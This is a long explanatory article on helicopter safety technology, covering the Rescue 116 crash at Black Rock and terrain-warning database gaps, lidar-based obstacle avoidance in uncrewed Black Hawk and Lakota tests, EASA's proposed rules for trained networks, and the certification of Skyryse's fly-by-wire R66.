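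The low-altitude setting exists because rescue crews fly low on purpose and would otherwise get constant false alarms. In its manual, Honeywell told pilots to keep all terrain in sight while using the setting. CHC allowed its crews to use it for low rescue procedures at night and in cloud, when pilots often can't see all the terrain.

The Mark XXII also had alerts that needed no map. One used the radar altimeter to detect ground rising quickly towards the helicopter. It can work over a hillside, but it gives almost no warning of an island that rises steeply from flat sea. The low-altitude setting made this alert less sensitive too.

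### Errors in the database

Thales, another manufacturer, uses separate databases for airports, obstacles and terrain, and takes some of its terrain heights from a Space Shuttle radar survey, according to its *HTAWS*. This kind of terrain map is a grid of heights, so a small island can disappear if the mapmaker treats its square as sea. The S-92's obstacle database covered only man-made objects more than 100 feet high, and not all of those. It had no obstacles for some parts of the world.

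An object recorded in the wrong place may be almost as dangerous as one missing from the database. If the map puts a mast too far along the track, the alert is late by the distance error divided by the helicopter's speed. At 95 knots, an error of 500 metres delays the alert by about 10 seconds.

Around large airports, someone usually notices such errors because many airlines fly the same approaches with the same equipment. CHC was the only company using its route guide, and nobody recorded how often crews flew each route. Pilots had still complained about obstacles years before the accident, according to Vertical's *Pilots complained of obstacles years before fatal Irish Coast Guard S-92 crash*. CHC had a database for tracking safety problems, but the staff who revised the guide in 2013 did not use it to track which routes had been test-flown.

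Certification does not solve this problem. The Mark XXII was one of the first two systems that the FAA approved to its helicopter standard, according to AOPA's *Honeywell HTAWS first to receive FAA approval*. Approval tests can show that the computer gives the right alert for a hill in its database, but not that the database includes every hill.

### From a warning to a turn

The winchman, who sat at the infrared camera's screen in the cabin, saw the island first. The camera detects differences in temperature, so it can pick out a rock against the sea in the dark, although mist and drizzle shorten its range.

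The distances in the table are based on a ground speed of 95 knots (49 metres per second). This speed fits the co-pilot's report, 47 seconds before impact, that the waypoint was 1.3 miles away.

| Local time | Seconds left | Distance to impact | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:45:21 | 47 | 2.3 km | The co-pilot gives the distance to BLKMO |
| 00:45:37 | 31 | 1.5 km | The co-pilot reports small radar targets six miles away |
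| 00:45:40 | 28 | 1.4 km | An automatic voice calls "altitude"; the commander says it is just a small island, BLKMO itself |
| 00:45:56 | 12 | 600 m | The winchman reports an island directly ahead and suggests turning right |
| 00:46:02 | 6 | 300 m | After checking which way to turn, the commander asks the co-pilot to select heading mode |
| 00:46:04 | 4 | 200 m | The co-pilot confirms the selection; the winchman urges the commander to turn at once |
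| 00:46:08 | 0 | 0 | The helicopter, pitching up and rolling right, hits the western end of the rock |

The "altitude" call at 00:45:40 referred to the helicopter's height above the surface directly below it. Black Rock was still nearly a mile ahead, so it cannot have caused the call. The crew had set their radar height alert to 180 feet, and if that setting triggered the call, a low rock or a 20-foot loss of height would have been enough. The commander's explanation was reasonable for someone who believed the island at the waypoint was small and low, but it may also have made the winchman's warning 16 seconds later seem less urgent.

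The winchman could see an island on the camera, but the picture did not show how far away it was. CHC's manual warned crews not to judge distance by the camera alone. The commander had to decide whether his warning was urgent, which way to go and how to steer the helicopter there. She asked the winchman to confirm the turn, and he answered "twenty degrees right".

She then followed CHC's procedure, which required the pilot flying to ask the pilot monitoring to change most autopilot modes below 500 feet at night, so that both would know what the autopilot was doing. The rule is sensible on an ordinary approach because it helps pilots catch wrong selections, but here the exchange took two of the last six seconds.

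If Rescue 116 had started turning right at the winchman's first call, it would have been roughly 135 metres further right by the time it reached the rock. A turn started four seconds before impact would have moved it only about 27 metres. These estimates assume a 20-degree turn at 77 knots with 20 degrees of bank, which takes about four seconds and moves the helicopter 27 metres sideways. After the turn, it moves a further 13.5 metres sideways every second. The estimates leave out the wind and the time needed to roll into the bank, and the roll would have used up much of those four seconds. Whether 135 metres would have been enough depends on exactly where the track crossed the island.

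Climbing might have been quicker. A gentle pull-up that adds a quarter of the helicopter's weight to the rotor's lift raises it by

½ × 0.25 g × t²

or about 100 feet in five seconds. That would have cleared a 282-foot rock with little to spare. Even without extra engine power, the helicopter would have slowed only from 77 to about 61 knots. But to choose between climbing and turning, the commander needed to know how high the island was, and she had no time to look it up.

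Some alerts from a terrain warning system include the instruction "pull up", but the pilot still has to carry it out. To avoid the obstacle by itself, an automatic system would also need the obstacle's size, a clear route round or over it, and the authority to fly that route. If it relied on the same stored map, it would have flown into Black Rock too. Some experimental helicopters therefore detect obstacles with lidar and change their own route to avoid them.

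### New routes, old maps

In April 2017, a month after the accident, the investigators recommended that CHC review all its Irish routes. They wanted better information about obstacle heights and clearances, the descent to be flown, and the gaps in the terrain warning database. CHC also changed its simulator training to include following a route in one of the night rescue missions. The simulator had not contained the routes before the accident.

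Ireland's mapping agency gave the aviation authority new measurements of Black Rock, and the charts published in May 2019 show it as 262 feet high. CHC began to keep formal records of the maps it loaded onto its helicopters, but its procedures do not include checking what the maps show. CHC's view was that a state agency with the right expertise supplies them, and that crews can report mistakes. Checking for mistakes would not have prevented the problem with the laptop, because its map was accurate for the area it covered. Preventing that problem required someone to notice that a helicopter would be flying beyond the map's edge.

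The final report appeared in November 2021, after one of the parties forced a review of some of its findings that involved 44 days of hearings. It made 42 recommendations, which according to AIN covered navigation, training, survival, regulation and much else. SKYbrary's *S92, manoeuvring, near Black Rock Western Ireland, 2017* lists ineffective regulatory oversight and the operator's inadequate procedures among the features of the accident.

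### Terrain and wire warnings in 2026

Before the final report, HeliOffshore (2018), the offshore industry's safety association, was already promoting upgraded helicopter warning systems that would alert pilots earlier. A new technical standard can increase the warning time by up to 600 percent, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Major safety boost for offshore helicopters moves closer*. EASA's *FAQ n.48797* explains that the British specifications behind this work should also produce fewer false warnings, and that they add alerts for a helicopter approaching the limits of safe flight. These changes would help a crew flying towards terrain that is in the database, but they would not add an island that is missing from it.

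The S-92 does not yet have the full upgrade. Since 1 January 2025, Britain has required it on certain S-92As used offshore, but Sikorsky and the operators missed that deadline. In a letter of 16 March 2026, Sikorsky committed to finishing the work by 30 June 2027, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Sikorsky S92A Helicopter Offshore Operations* sets out an exemption that lets the helicopters keep flying until then.

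In the United States, air ambulance helicopters have needed a terrain warning system since April 2017. The rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 135.605*, also requires the flight manual to explain how the crew should respond to the system's warnings. When Rescue 116's winchman saw the island, he had no such agreed response, or at least none that the commander could carry out without first asking a question. The technical standard behind the American rule dates from 2008, and CustomsMobile's copy of the US regulations, checked in May 2025, still referred to it.

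Wires are harder to map than islands because there are so many of them and new ones keep going up. According to the S-92's manual, its system would not warn of power lines. Garmin sells a function called WireAware, which alerts pilots to power lines and shows them on a cockpit screen. Plane & Pilot's *HTAWS Field Approvals Announced* calls it "wire-strike avoidance technology", but the pilot still has to avoid the wire. A pilot alerted in a valley must find the wire, or the pylons at either end, and decide whether there is room to climb over it. If the line went up after the last database update, there may be no alert.

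## Uncrewed Black Hawks and Lakotas: helicopters that avoid obstacles and assess landing sites

A helicopter that measures its surroundings in flight can avoid an island or a mast missing from every database. On 19 November 2026, a Black Hawk flying from Tullahoma, Tennessee, steered around obstacles it had detected with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Near Earth Autonomy, a company in Pittsburgh, had converted the helicopter to fly with or without a pilot and calls it the RUC-60. The software flew the helicopter with two safety pilots aboard, according to AIN's *Near Earth Autonomy’s RUC-60 Black Hawk Avoids Obstacles in Autonomous Test* (2026).

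Greet (2026) reported in *Robinson Partners With Skyryse to Develop Uncrewed R66 Helicopter* that Sikorsky and Airbus are testing similar conversions and that Robinson is planning an uncrewed R66. The tests provide evidence about two of the pilot's decisions, how to keep clear of obstacles and where to land, but almost none about whether the weather is fit for flying.

### The flights in Tennessee

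Operators at ground stations planned each mission, launched it and monitored the helicopter after it had flown out of sight. The RUC-60 took off and landed by itself, followed the terrain at 300 feet, and checked unprepared landing sites for slopes and other hazards. When it was more than 45 nautical miles (83 km) away, the operators ordered it to hold position, and it did.

Following terrain is harder than holding a radar height over the sea, because an autopilot that relies on a radar altimeter starts to climb only after the ground below has begun to rise. At 100 knots (185 km/h), a slope that rises one metre in ten requires a climb of about 1,000 feet per minute. A forward-looking sensor allows the autopilot to start climbing before the helicopter reaches the slope.

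Near Earth's video of the exercise shows the helicopter low over a runway, with graphics overlaid. White dots mark lidar echoes from a line of trees. A red line marks the path the trees block, and a green line rises over them.

Near Earth's software, called Captain, takes over the crew's work from engine start to shutdown, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy, Honeywell Advance Unmanned Black Hawk for Contested Logistics*. Captain chooses the path in place of the pilot, but the layers of an ordinary autopilot remain beneath it. The path is flown by a four-axis autopilot from Moog, which owns Genesys, the maker of HeliSAS. In July 2025 this autopilot took a Black Hawk through takeoff, hover and landing without a pilot moving the stick.

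The *Near Earth Autonomy Success Report* from DARPA, the US defence research agency, traces Captain to a prototype from a small-business project that the agency sponsored. When Honeywell (2025) announced a first autonomous flight with Near Earth for a Marine Corps supply programme, it still listed automated obstacle avoidance among future tests.

### From laser pulses to a map

The companies say much more about what their helicopters do than about how the software works, so the steps below are the ones commonly used in robotics. The numbers are illustrative.

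A lidar sends out a short pulse of light and times the echo. The distance to the object is

r = c t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t the time between pulse and echo. An echo that arrives after five millionths of a second comes from 750 metres away. To place it on a map, the computer also needs to know where the lidar was and which way it was pointing:

p = x + r R u

Here p is the position of the object, x the position of the lidar, u the direction of the beam relative to the airframe, and R the rotation that accounts for the helicopter's heading, pitch and roll. The accuracy of the map therefore depends on the same gyros that steady the helicopter. A one-degree error in the estimated attitude makes an object 750 metres away appear 13 metres from its true position, which is most of the width of a Black Hawk's rotor.

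A single echo might come from a tree, a bird or a raindrop. To tell them apart, the computer divides the air into cubes, perhaps a metre wide, and tracks the odds that each one contains something solid. Suppose every echo from inside a cube multiplies its odds by four, and every pulse that passes through halves them. If the odds start even, two echoes raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. One echo followed by three clear passes leaves odds of 1 to 2, and after a few more clear passes the cube is almost certainly empty.

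Some cubes stay unknown because no pulse has reached them, such as those behind a hill. One way to handle them is to let the helicopter fly towards them, but slowly enough to stop within the space already known to be empty. If the computer assumed unknown cubes were empty, the helicopter might hit a mast hidden behind the hill, but if it assumed they were all solid, the helicopter could hardly go anywhere.

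### Finding a path that keeps its distance

The computer next enlarges every solid object by the required clearance. For a Black Hawk this might be 30 metres, made up of about 8 for the rotor's radius, a few for errors in the map and the rest as a margin. The computer can then treat the helicopter as a single point and search for a path that stays outside the enlarged objects.

A common search method builds many partial routes through the cubes and always extends the one with the lowest value of

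cost so far + straight-line distance to the goal

No route can be shorter than a straight line, so if the planner scores routes by distance alone, the first route to reach the goal is the shortest one on the map. Engineers can also penalise routes that pass close to obstacles or fly high where an enemy might see the helicopter. They also have to rule out corners too sharp for a helicopter to fly. At 100 knots with 20 degrees of bank, a turn has a radius of about 740 metres.

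Suppose the helicopter is 15 metres up and the trees ahead are 25 metres tall. To clear them by 30 metres, it must climb 40 metres. At 5 metres per second this takes eight seconds, during which the helicopter covers about 410 metres. If the computer needs another two seconds to detect the trees and change the plan, the lidar must pick them up from at least 510 metres away.

Stopping takes more room. The distance is

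d = v t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. At 100 knots, or 51.4 metres per second, with a delay of 2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s²,

d = 51.4 × 2 + 51.4² / 4

which is about 760 metres. By the earlier formula a = g tan θ, braking this hard tilts the thrust back by 11 or 12 degrees, close to the most that Sikorsky expects of an S-92's nose in an automatic approach. At that autopilot's own limit of 1.5 knots per second, stopping would take 1.8 kilometres.

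A planner must still leave room to stop, even though climbing is quicker, because there may be cloud above the trees or the ground behind them may keep rising. The sensor's range therefore limits the helicopter's speed. If the lidar detects an obstacle only at 500 metres, the same delay and braking allow about 80 knots. The RUC-60's long-range lidar matters mainly because it lets the helicopter fly faster at low altitude.

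### Scoring a landing place

To judge a landing place, the computer takes the lidar points from a patch of ground and finds the flat surface that fits them best:

z = m x + n y + k

Here z is the height of the surface at the position (x, y), m and n describe how steeply it rises in the two directions, and k is its height at the starting point. The slope is

arctan √(m² + n²)

With m at 0.08 and n at 0.06, the ground rises 10 centimetres per metre, a slope of 5.7 degrees. Roughness is how far the individual points lie from the fitted surface. A boulder in a level field hardly changes the slope but stands well above that surface.

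The patch also has to be large enough. A Black Hawk's rotor is 16.4 metres across, so a designer might require a clear circle of 30 metres and a way in and out that keeps the usual distance from trees. The computer discards every patch that breaks a limit, then ranks the rest. A simple score, with lower values better, is

slope / greatest slope + roughness / greatest roughness

Suppose the limits are 7 degrees of slope and 30 centimetres of bump height, and each site's score is the sum of its slope and bump height, each divided by its limit. A lower score is better. A site with a 2-degree slope and 20-centimetre bumps scores 0.95, while one with a 5-degree slope and 5-centimetre bumps scores 0.88, so the helicopter chooses the steeper, smoother site. If the designer counts slope twice, the scores become 1.24 and 1.60, and the helicopter chooses the flatter site. Its choice therefore depends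 on a person's decision about how many centimetres of bump count as much as one degree of slope.

Distance makes this harder. Neighbouring beams a tenth of a degree apart are nearly 90 centimetres apart at 500 metres. Where they strike level ground at an angle of 5 degrees, they land 10 metres apart, and a boulder can easily lie between them. A rough site may therefore look smooth from far away, so the computer has to check it again on the way down, while the helicopter can still go around.

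Measuring shape alone also misses much of what a pilot would notice. A bog or frozen pond can be flat and smooth but unsafe to land on. The echoes from tall grass may come from its tips and hide a ditch. A pilot who saw a fuel truck on the parking spot would also consider who was likely to drive up next. Near Earth reports that the RUC-60 assessed "slopes and other hazards", but that description does not specify how many of these dangers it can recognise.

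Even a small error rate would matter in service. Near Earth Autonomy says it wants one Black Hawk to deliver up to 90,000 pounds (41 tonnes) a day in loads of up to 5,000 pounds. Reaching that total would take at least 18 deliveries. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) gives a larger load of 8,000 pounds. At 18 deliveries a day, a system that chose a bad landing site once in a thousand deliveries would do so about every eight weeks.

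### Wires, dust, rain and other traffic

A rule that removes stray echoes from the map can also remove a power line. Suppose one in ten pulses passing through a cube hits a wire inside it. By the rule above, that one echo multiplies the odds by four, but each of the nine misses halves them. After ten pulses the odds have fallen by a factor of 128, so the computer has almost erased the wire from the map.

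Thin objects also return little light. If the laser spot is 25 centimetres wide when it reaches a wire one centimetre thick, the wire intercepts about a twentieth of the light. Designers can keep weak, isolated echoes instead of discarding them, and look for several that lie along a sagging line. They can also detect the pylons, which are much easier to see, and assume that wires hang between them. Both methods will sometimes produce false detections that make the helicopter climb or stop unnecessarily, but this is usually acceptable on a cargo flight.

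Fog and rain shorten the lidar's range just when a pilot would most want it. If visibility V is the distance at which about 5 percent of the light gets through, the share of an echo that survives the trip out and back is roughly

e^(−6r / V)

In one-mile visibility like that near Calabasas, an obstacle 760 metres away returns about 6 percent of the light it would return through perfectly clear air. A powerful sensor may still detect a cliff from that much light, but probably not a wire.

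Dust is worst at landing, because the helicopter's own downwash raises it. Lidar pulses bounce off the cloud, which the computer can mistake for a wall surrounding the helicopter. The computer can fall back on the map it made before the dust rose, as long as it can still determine its position to within a metre or so, but that map won't show a vehicle that drives onto the site afterwards. Radar penetrates dust and rain better than lidar but produces a much coarser picture.

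Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration Of MATRIX Autonomy Suite On U.S. Army’s UH‑60MX* (2026) lists safe flight in poor visibility as a benefit of the company's software but gives no test results for it. Near Earth includes poor-visibility flight, obstacle avoidance and landing-site evaluation in the RUC-60's "target configuration", and the November flights demonstrated the last two. Judging by the published results, flight in dust or fog is still a goal.

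The stopping distance is valid only if the obstacle stays still. Two helicopters flying towards each other, each at 100 knots, close a gap of 760 metres in about seven seconds. To avoid a moving object, the computer must estimate the object's speed from successive echoes and predict where it will be. The prediction fails if the other pilot turns. Near Earth Autonomy lists detecting and avoiding other aircraft among the RUC-60's intended functions. In Tennessee, the safety pilots talked to air traffic control.

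### MATRIX: from imagined buildings to real fires

Sikorsky had flown a Black Hawk with nobody aboard almost five years earlier. DARPA's *ALIAS equipped Black Hawk helicopter completes first uninhabited flight* (2022) records the 30-minute flight over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, on 5 February 2022. Sikorsky's MATRIX software was central to a DARPA programme to automate much of a flight crew's work.

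Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022), an account from Sikorsky's parent company, describes a pilot turning a cockpit switch from two to zero, getting out and walking away. The helicopter then ran its checklist, started its engines, took off, flew the mission, landed and shut itself down. During the flight, it repeatedly changed its route to avoid city buildings.

According to Breaking Defense, the simulated buildings represented downtown Manhattan, and the helicopter flew a preprogrammed mission after a 10-minute flight with safety pilots. Coffee or Die reports that it climbed to about 4,000 feet and flew faster than 100 knots. Simulating the buildings was a sensible way to test the computer's route planning, because a mistake could not cause a collision. The flight showed that the software could operate a helicopter from start to finish and replan in real time. It did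 not test whether a lidar could detect a building, since the sensor data was simulated.

In April 2025 Sikorsky and Rain, a Californian company that makes firefighting software, tested MATRIX on real fires. A ground operator with a tablet told the helicopter to fly to a water source, fill its bucket in a hover, and find a burning pile of brush. Gusts reached 30 knots, and safety pilots were aboard, according to AIN (2025). An autonomous aircraft and a piloted helicopter worked in the same fire traffic area at the same time, which FlightGlobal calls a first.

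Wind and smoke made this a better test than flying in clear, calm air. But local firefighters had prepared the fires, so the crew did not have to decide whether to enter a valley where a fire was spreading, or whether people on the ground were in the way. In Lockheed Martin's *Rain and Sikorsky Test Advanced Aerial Firefighting Technologies* (2025), Rain's chief executive, Maxwell Brodie, said autonomy "can help a pilot". Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and CAL FIRE Join Forces to Enhance Autonomous Aerial Firefighting Technologies* (2025) then announced five years of joint work with California's state fire service. Ryan notes that the firefighting version was still in development in November 2026.

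The military tests went further in giving control to people who were not pilots. In August 2025 a National Guard sergeant learned to use the tablet in less than an hour, then planned and commanded missions during an exercise in Michigan. According to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First To Plan And Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025), from a boat on Lake Huron the sergeant sent a load to a place 70 nautical miles away. On other flights the helicopter hovered while soldiers underneath hooked up a 2,900-pound water tank, and later rocket-launcher tubes. A soldier aboard the helicopter also commanded a simulated patient transfer.

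A person can learn to command the helicopter in less than an hour, but that is hardly enough time to learn when a valley fills with fog. Someone else, or the software, has to supply that knowledge. The company did not describe how the exercise divided this responsibility.

In March 2026 Sikorsky delivered the UH-60MX, a fly-by-wire Black Hawk with MATRIX, to the US Army. The Army will use it to test autonomy and to work out how units should operate such aircraft. By late April two Black Hawks had flown side by side under automatic control, according to Lockheed Martin's *When Autonomy Flies the Mission* (2026). It lists totals of more than 1,000 flight hours and 500 successful demonstrations.

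Sikorsky's next step is the U-Hawk, a Black Hawk with no place for a safety pilot who could take over from the software. Clamshell doors and a ramp replace the cockpit, which gives 25 percent more room for cargo (Lockheed Martin, 2025). The U-Hawk had not flown by mid-October 2026, but Valduga (2026), in *Sikorsky quer manter o Black Hawk em operação até 2070*, expected a first flight before the end of the year.

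### The Lakota

Airbus is converting a smaller helicopter, the UH-72 Lakota, into an uncrewed cargo carrier called the MQ-72C. The customer is the Marine Corps, which wants to supply small units spread over long distances. Airbus and its partners, including the autonomy company Shield AI, held their seventh test event in September 2026 at Grand Prairie, Texas.

This test mainly demonstrated handing control of the helicopter from one ground location to another. A team more than 20 kilometres from the main ground station took over with a portable tablet, ordered several automatic manoeuvres and handed control back. Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026), a company statement, also reports more precise takeoffs and landings and changes to keep the equipment cool in hot places. It does not mention whether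 a safety pilot was aboard.

According to Udinmwen (2026), in *'Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away'*, a safety pilot did ride along on five demonstrations for the US Army but never touched the controls. On those flights, the helicopter flew around airspace that had suddenly become restricted. This ability is useful, but a restricted zone can be given to the computer as a set of coordinates, so avoiding one tests route planning, as the imagined Manhattan did, but not the sensors.

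Handing over control can leave people unsure who is flying, a problem long familiar to crews of two pilots. On LN-ONT, the S-92 that flew backwards near a Norwegian rig, one pilot was for a time unsure who had control. Two teams 20 kilometres apart can make the same mistake, and neither can see the other's hands on the controls. The Texas test showed that the handover works when everyone expects it.

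### Who was aboard, and who chose the day

The tests look different when the people aboard stand next to what the helicopter had to avoid.

| Test | People aboard | What the helicopter had to avoid or find |
|---|---|---|
| MATRIX Black Hawk, February 2022 | Nobody | Simulated buildings |
| MATRIX Black Hawk, April 2025 | Safety pilots | Prepared fires, with a piloted helicopter in the area |
| MQ-72C, demonstrations for the Army | A safety pilot | Newly restricted airspace |
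| RUC-60, November 2026 | Two safety pilots | Real obstacles and unprepared landing sites |

None of these tests required an uncrewed helicopter to find and avoid real obstacles. The uncrewed flight avoided simulated buildings, and two pilots were aboard for the flights that avoided real obstacles. Near Earth expects to fly the RUC-60 without a pilot in late 2027 or 2028.

Samuel Dinnar, Near Earth's chief strategy officer, told AIN that the safety pilots did not need to intervene during several flights. That is a good result, but the sample is small. If there were five such flights, for example, the true share of flights that need an intervention could still be as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence used in the earlier estimate of crash rates. Counting interventions can also miss mediocre flying. The commander of LN-OIJ waited while the nose rose too far because the approach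 still looked almost normal, and a safety pilot may likewise let a mediocre approach continue. Near Earth could make a stronger case by publishing how close the helicopter came to each obstacle, and how often it rejected a good landing site or accepted a poor one.

Larger totals do not show how often these systems fail. Near Earth reports 11,000 autonomous flights and 3,000 hours, an average of 16 minutes per flight, and has installed its systems in 60 types of aircraft. Sikorsky reports 500 successful demonstrations but not how many were unsuccessful. Even if Sikorsky had no accidents in its 1,000 hours, the true accident rate could be as high as three per 1,000 hours, which would be unacceptable for carrying passengers.

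People also chose when to fly. The first empty Black Hawk took off on a clear, cold morning. In Tennessee, operators launched every mission. None of the companies has reported that its software cancelled a flight because of the weather, or abandoned one because the cloud was lower than forecast. These tests therefore included nothing like the choice N72EX's pilot faced at Burbank, whether to land or fly on.

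The RUC-60 will need a way to handle bad weather without an operator, because Near Earth intends it to work without a continuous data link. An operator 45 nautical miles away can order a hold only while the link works. If the link fails as the helicopter meets a bank of cloud, the computer has to choose whether to continue, wait, turn back or land, and waiting uses fuel. Engineers can write rules for that choice in advance. They can also test the computer's choices in flight by cutting the link in marginal weather, with safety pilots aboard, and counting how often the pilots agree with them.

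Cargo makes some of these choices easier. In the earlier comparison for rescue flights, the acceptable risk depended on how many crew might die. With nobody aboard, the remaining risk is to the aircraft, the load and anyone underneath. An army may reasonably send an uncrewed helicopter through weather or gunfire that it would not ask a crew to face. The helicopter can also abandon a delivery at the first doubtful sensor reading, usually with no worse result than late supplies.

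Passengers can die in a crash, and a wounded passenger may die if the helicopter turns back. Near Earth's chief executive, Sanjiv Singh, has suggested that the same software could later be used to carry casualties. A good record with cargo would support trusting the software to fly them, but would help little in deciding how much risk it should take with a patient aboard. AIN (2026) quotes the company's technology chief, Lyle Chamberlain, as saying, "Once you remove the pilot, you have to re-evaluate the entire operation."

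### European rules for trained networks

Ordinary software is enough to find a flat surface or the shortest route, and engineers can check it against written requirements. Recognising a wire or a person in a camera image often requires a neural network, a program trained on examples. Its developers do not write the rules it follows, so they cannot check them line by line. It may also fail on scenes unlike any in its training.

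Near Earth calls Captain "deterministic", which means that the same input always gives the same output. This doesn't show whether Captain contains trained networks, because a network that has stopped learning also gives the same output for the same input, even when that output is wrong.

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for such systems and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that learn from data, with or without labelled examples. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the requirements into the existing rules for each field of aviation.

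Under the proposal, a developer would first have to define the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a wire detector, this might mean daylight, light rain at most, and distances from 50 to 800 metres. The developer would then have to show that the training data cover those conditions, test the network on data not used to train it, and check that small changes in the image do not change the output much. If the data contained no snow, the developer could not claim that the system works in snow, and there would have to be a way to detect snow and warn the user. EASA would also require an assessment of how people use the system, explanations suited to their task, and monitoring in service.

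EASA sorts these systems by how much they decide, in a way that resembles the four stages of gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting:

- Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by marking wires on a screen or suggesting a landing site.
- Level 2 systems work as part of a team with a person. They may choose and carry out an action, but the person supervises and can take over.
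- Level 3 systems decide and act with little or no human supervision.

The 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. An air ambulance that offered its pilot three landing sites would fall under Level 1, and one that picked a site and flew there while the pilot watched would probably fall under Level 2. A helicopter with nobody aboard that lost its data link and chose its own landing site would fall under Level 3, which EASA has left for later.

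These rules would not apply to the American test aircraft. EASA does not regulate military helicopters, and European governments' own firefighting and rescue flights are normally outside its rules as well. The rules would apply to a company selling the same technology for civil cargo or passenger flights in Europe, and the level would depend on how the flight was supervised as well as on the software. With two safety pilots watching, a landing like those in Tennessee could count as Level 2. If the pilots stayed on the ground and the link failed, the same landing by the same software would be Level 3.

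## The Skyryse R66: what a regulator asks when software moves every control

Skyryse, a company in El Segundo, California, has built a helicopter in which software called SkyOS moves every control while a pilot aboard directs it. The helicopter, the Skyryse One, is based on the Robinson R66, a five-seater with a turbine engine. It is fly-by-wire, so no mechanical link runs from the cockpit to the rotors. Skyryse wants to sell it for private and commercial use, which requires FAA approval. However, several of the FAA's rules for small helicopters were written for helicopters in which the pilot moves the blades through rods.

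### One stick and two screens

Skyryse removes the cyclic, the collective and the pedals, along with the rods and cranks behind them. It keeps Robinson's engine, rotors and limits on how far the controls can move the blades. Computers running 1.3 million lines of code drive the actuators, according to Weitering (2025) in *Skyryse’s SkyOS Takes Flight on Cirrus SR22*.

AIN's *Skyryse Simulator Demonstrates a Simplified Future of Flight Control* (2024) describes the one remaining control, a stick between the front seats. Pushing it forward raises the target speed, which stays set when the pilot lets go. Tilting it sideways banks the helicopter, and twisting it turns the nose in a hover. A thumb lever controls climb and descent. The pilot starts the engine, lifts into a hover and sets down by tapping or swiping a screen.

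In an ordinary R66, the position of each control sets the angle of the blades. On the Skyryse One, the pilot requests a speed, a rate of climb or a rate of turn, and the computer works out the blade angles. Skyryse's own formulas are proprietary, but a simplified version would be

change in pitch angle = −k₁ (v₀ − v)

change in collective = k₂ (w₀ − w)

change in tail rotor = k₃ × change in collective + k₄ (r₀ − r)

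Here v is the airspeed, w the rate of climb and r the rate at which the nose turns. A small zero marks the value the pilot has requested, nose-up is positive, and the k's are gains.

Suppose a pilot in level flight requests a climb of 500 feet per minute. If k₂ is 0.02 percent of travel for each foot per minute, the computer raises the collective by 10 percent. With k₃ at 0.5, it also moves the tail rotor control by 5 percent, without waiting for the extra torque to swing the nose. If the speed starts to fall, the computer uses the first equation to lower the nose. Student pilots have to learn to make all these corrections themselves, with both hands and both feet.

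An ordinary four-axis autopilot makes similar calculations, but its pilot can overpower it. A pilot can override HeliSAS in an ordinary R66 with a few pounds of force, and an S-92 pilot can force the stick past the trim actuator. AIN's reviewer wiggled the Skyryse stick during an automatic landing and regained control at once, but this only cancelled the landing sequence. The computer still carried out every movement that followed. If the computer fails, the pilot cannot control the rotor by pushing harder on the stick.

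SkyOS also limits the pilot's commands. The simulator stopped banking at about 30 degrees even with the stick held fully to one side, according to Flexjet's *Skyryse* (2024). When AIN's reviewer held the thumb lever fully down from a hover at 64 feet, the helicopter descended at no more than 300 feet per minute and stopped above the ground. The descent-rate limit helps keep the rotor out of vortex ring state but doesn't prevent collisions with obstacles such as masts.

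### Demonstrations and approval

Skyryse has demonstrated automatic versions of three manoeuvres that pilots find difficult. In July 2023 a modified R66 landed automatically after a simulated engine failure, and the company reported dozens of repeats by that November. In December 2024 a Skyryse One built to the production design took off into a hover after one swipe on the screen. Niles notes in *Skyryse One Achieves Automated Hover* that a test aircraft had already done this many times. Skyryse (2025) announced an automatic landing the following February.

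The company called each of these a world first, which is true only with qualifications. Naval helicopters could hover automatically by the early 1960s, and a Sikorsky Black Hawk took off and landed by itself with nobody aboard in 2022. Skyryse's chief executive, Mark Groden, also claimed to have the first aircraft flown with a single stick, but Airbus (2023) had announced flights in which one stick replaced all three of a helicopter's controls. Skyryse differs in trying to get this equipment approved for a small helicopter that people can buy.

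By early December 2026, neither Skyryse nor the FAA had announced approval of the supplemental type certificate that Skyryse applied for on 10 April 2023. Such a certificate approves a change to an existing design. Skyryse received a special airworthiness certificate in October 2024, but AIN's *FAA Issues Special Airworthiness Cert for Skyryse One* (2024) quotes the company as saying that such certificates are for testing, research and crew training. In May 2025, the company announced that it could begin "for-credit" flight tests, whose results count towards approval (Skyryse, 2025).

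The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. In 2024 Flexjet reported that certification should be complete by the end of that year, while AIN reported 2025. By October 2025 Skyryse expected it in 2026. Fly-by-wire is new to the FAA's category of small helicopters, and the agency was still proposing requirements in August 2026, so the delay is not evidence of a fault in the design. The successful demonstrations are no substitute for approval, because they do not show how the helicopter behaves at every permitted weight, in strong winds, or with part of the system broken.

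When an aircraft has a feature that the existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that model. It has published four sets for the Skyryse R66, on structural strength, stability, cockpit indications and control limits. Only the set on stability appears to be final.

### Strength when the computer fails

Designers normally make a helicopter's structure strong enough for 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service. With mechanical controls, that load comes mainly from gusts, landings and the pilot's own manoeuvres. With a fly-by-wire computer, a fault could also load the structure by moving the blades without a command or by preventing the computer from limiting a violent manoeuvre.

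In August 2024 the FAA proposed that Skyryse account for such failures when it calculates the structure's strength. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), lets the company use a smaller margin for a failure that is sufficiently rare. It measures the exposure by

Q = T P

where P is the probability of the failure per hour, T the average time the helicopter flies with it, and Q the probability of being in that condition. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours. If the system reports it and the pilot lands after half an hour, Q is 5 in a million. If it stays hidden until an inspection every 100 hours, the helicopter flies with it for 50 hours on average, and Q is a hundred times greater.

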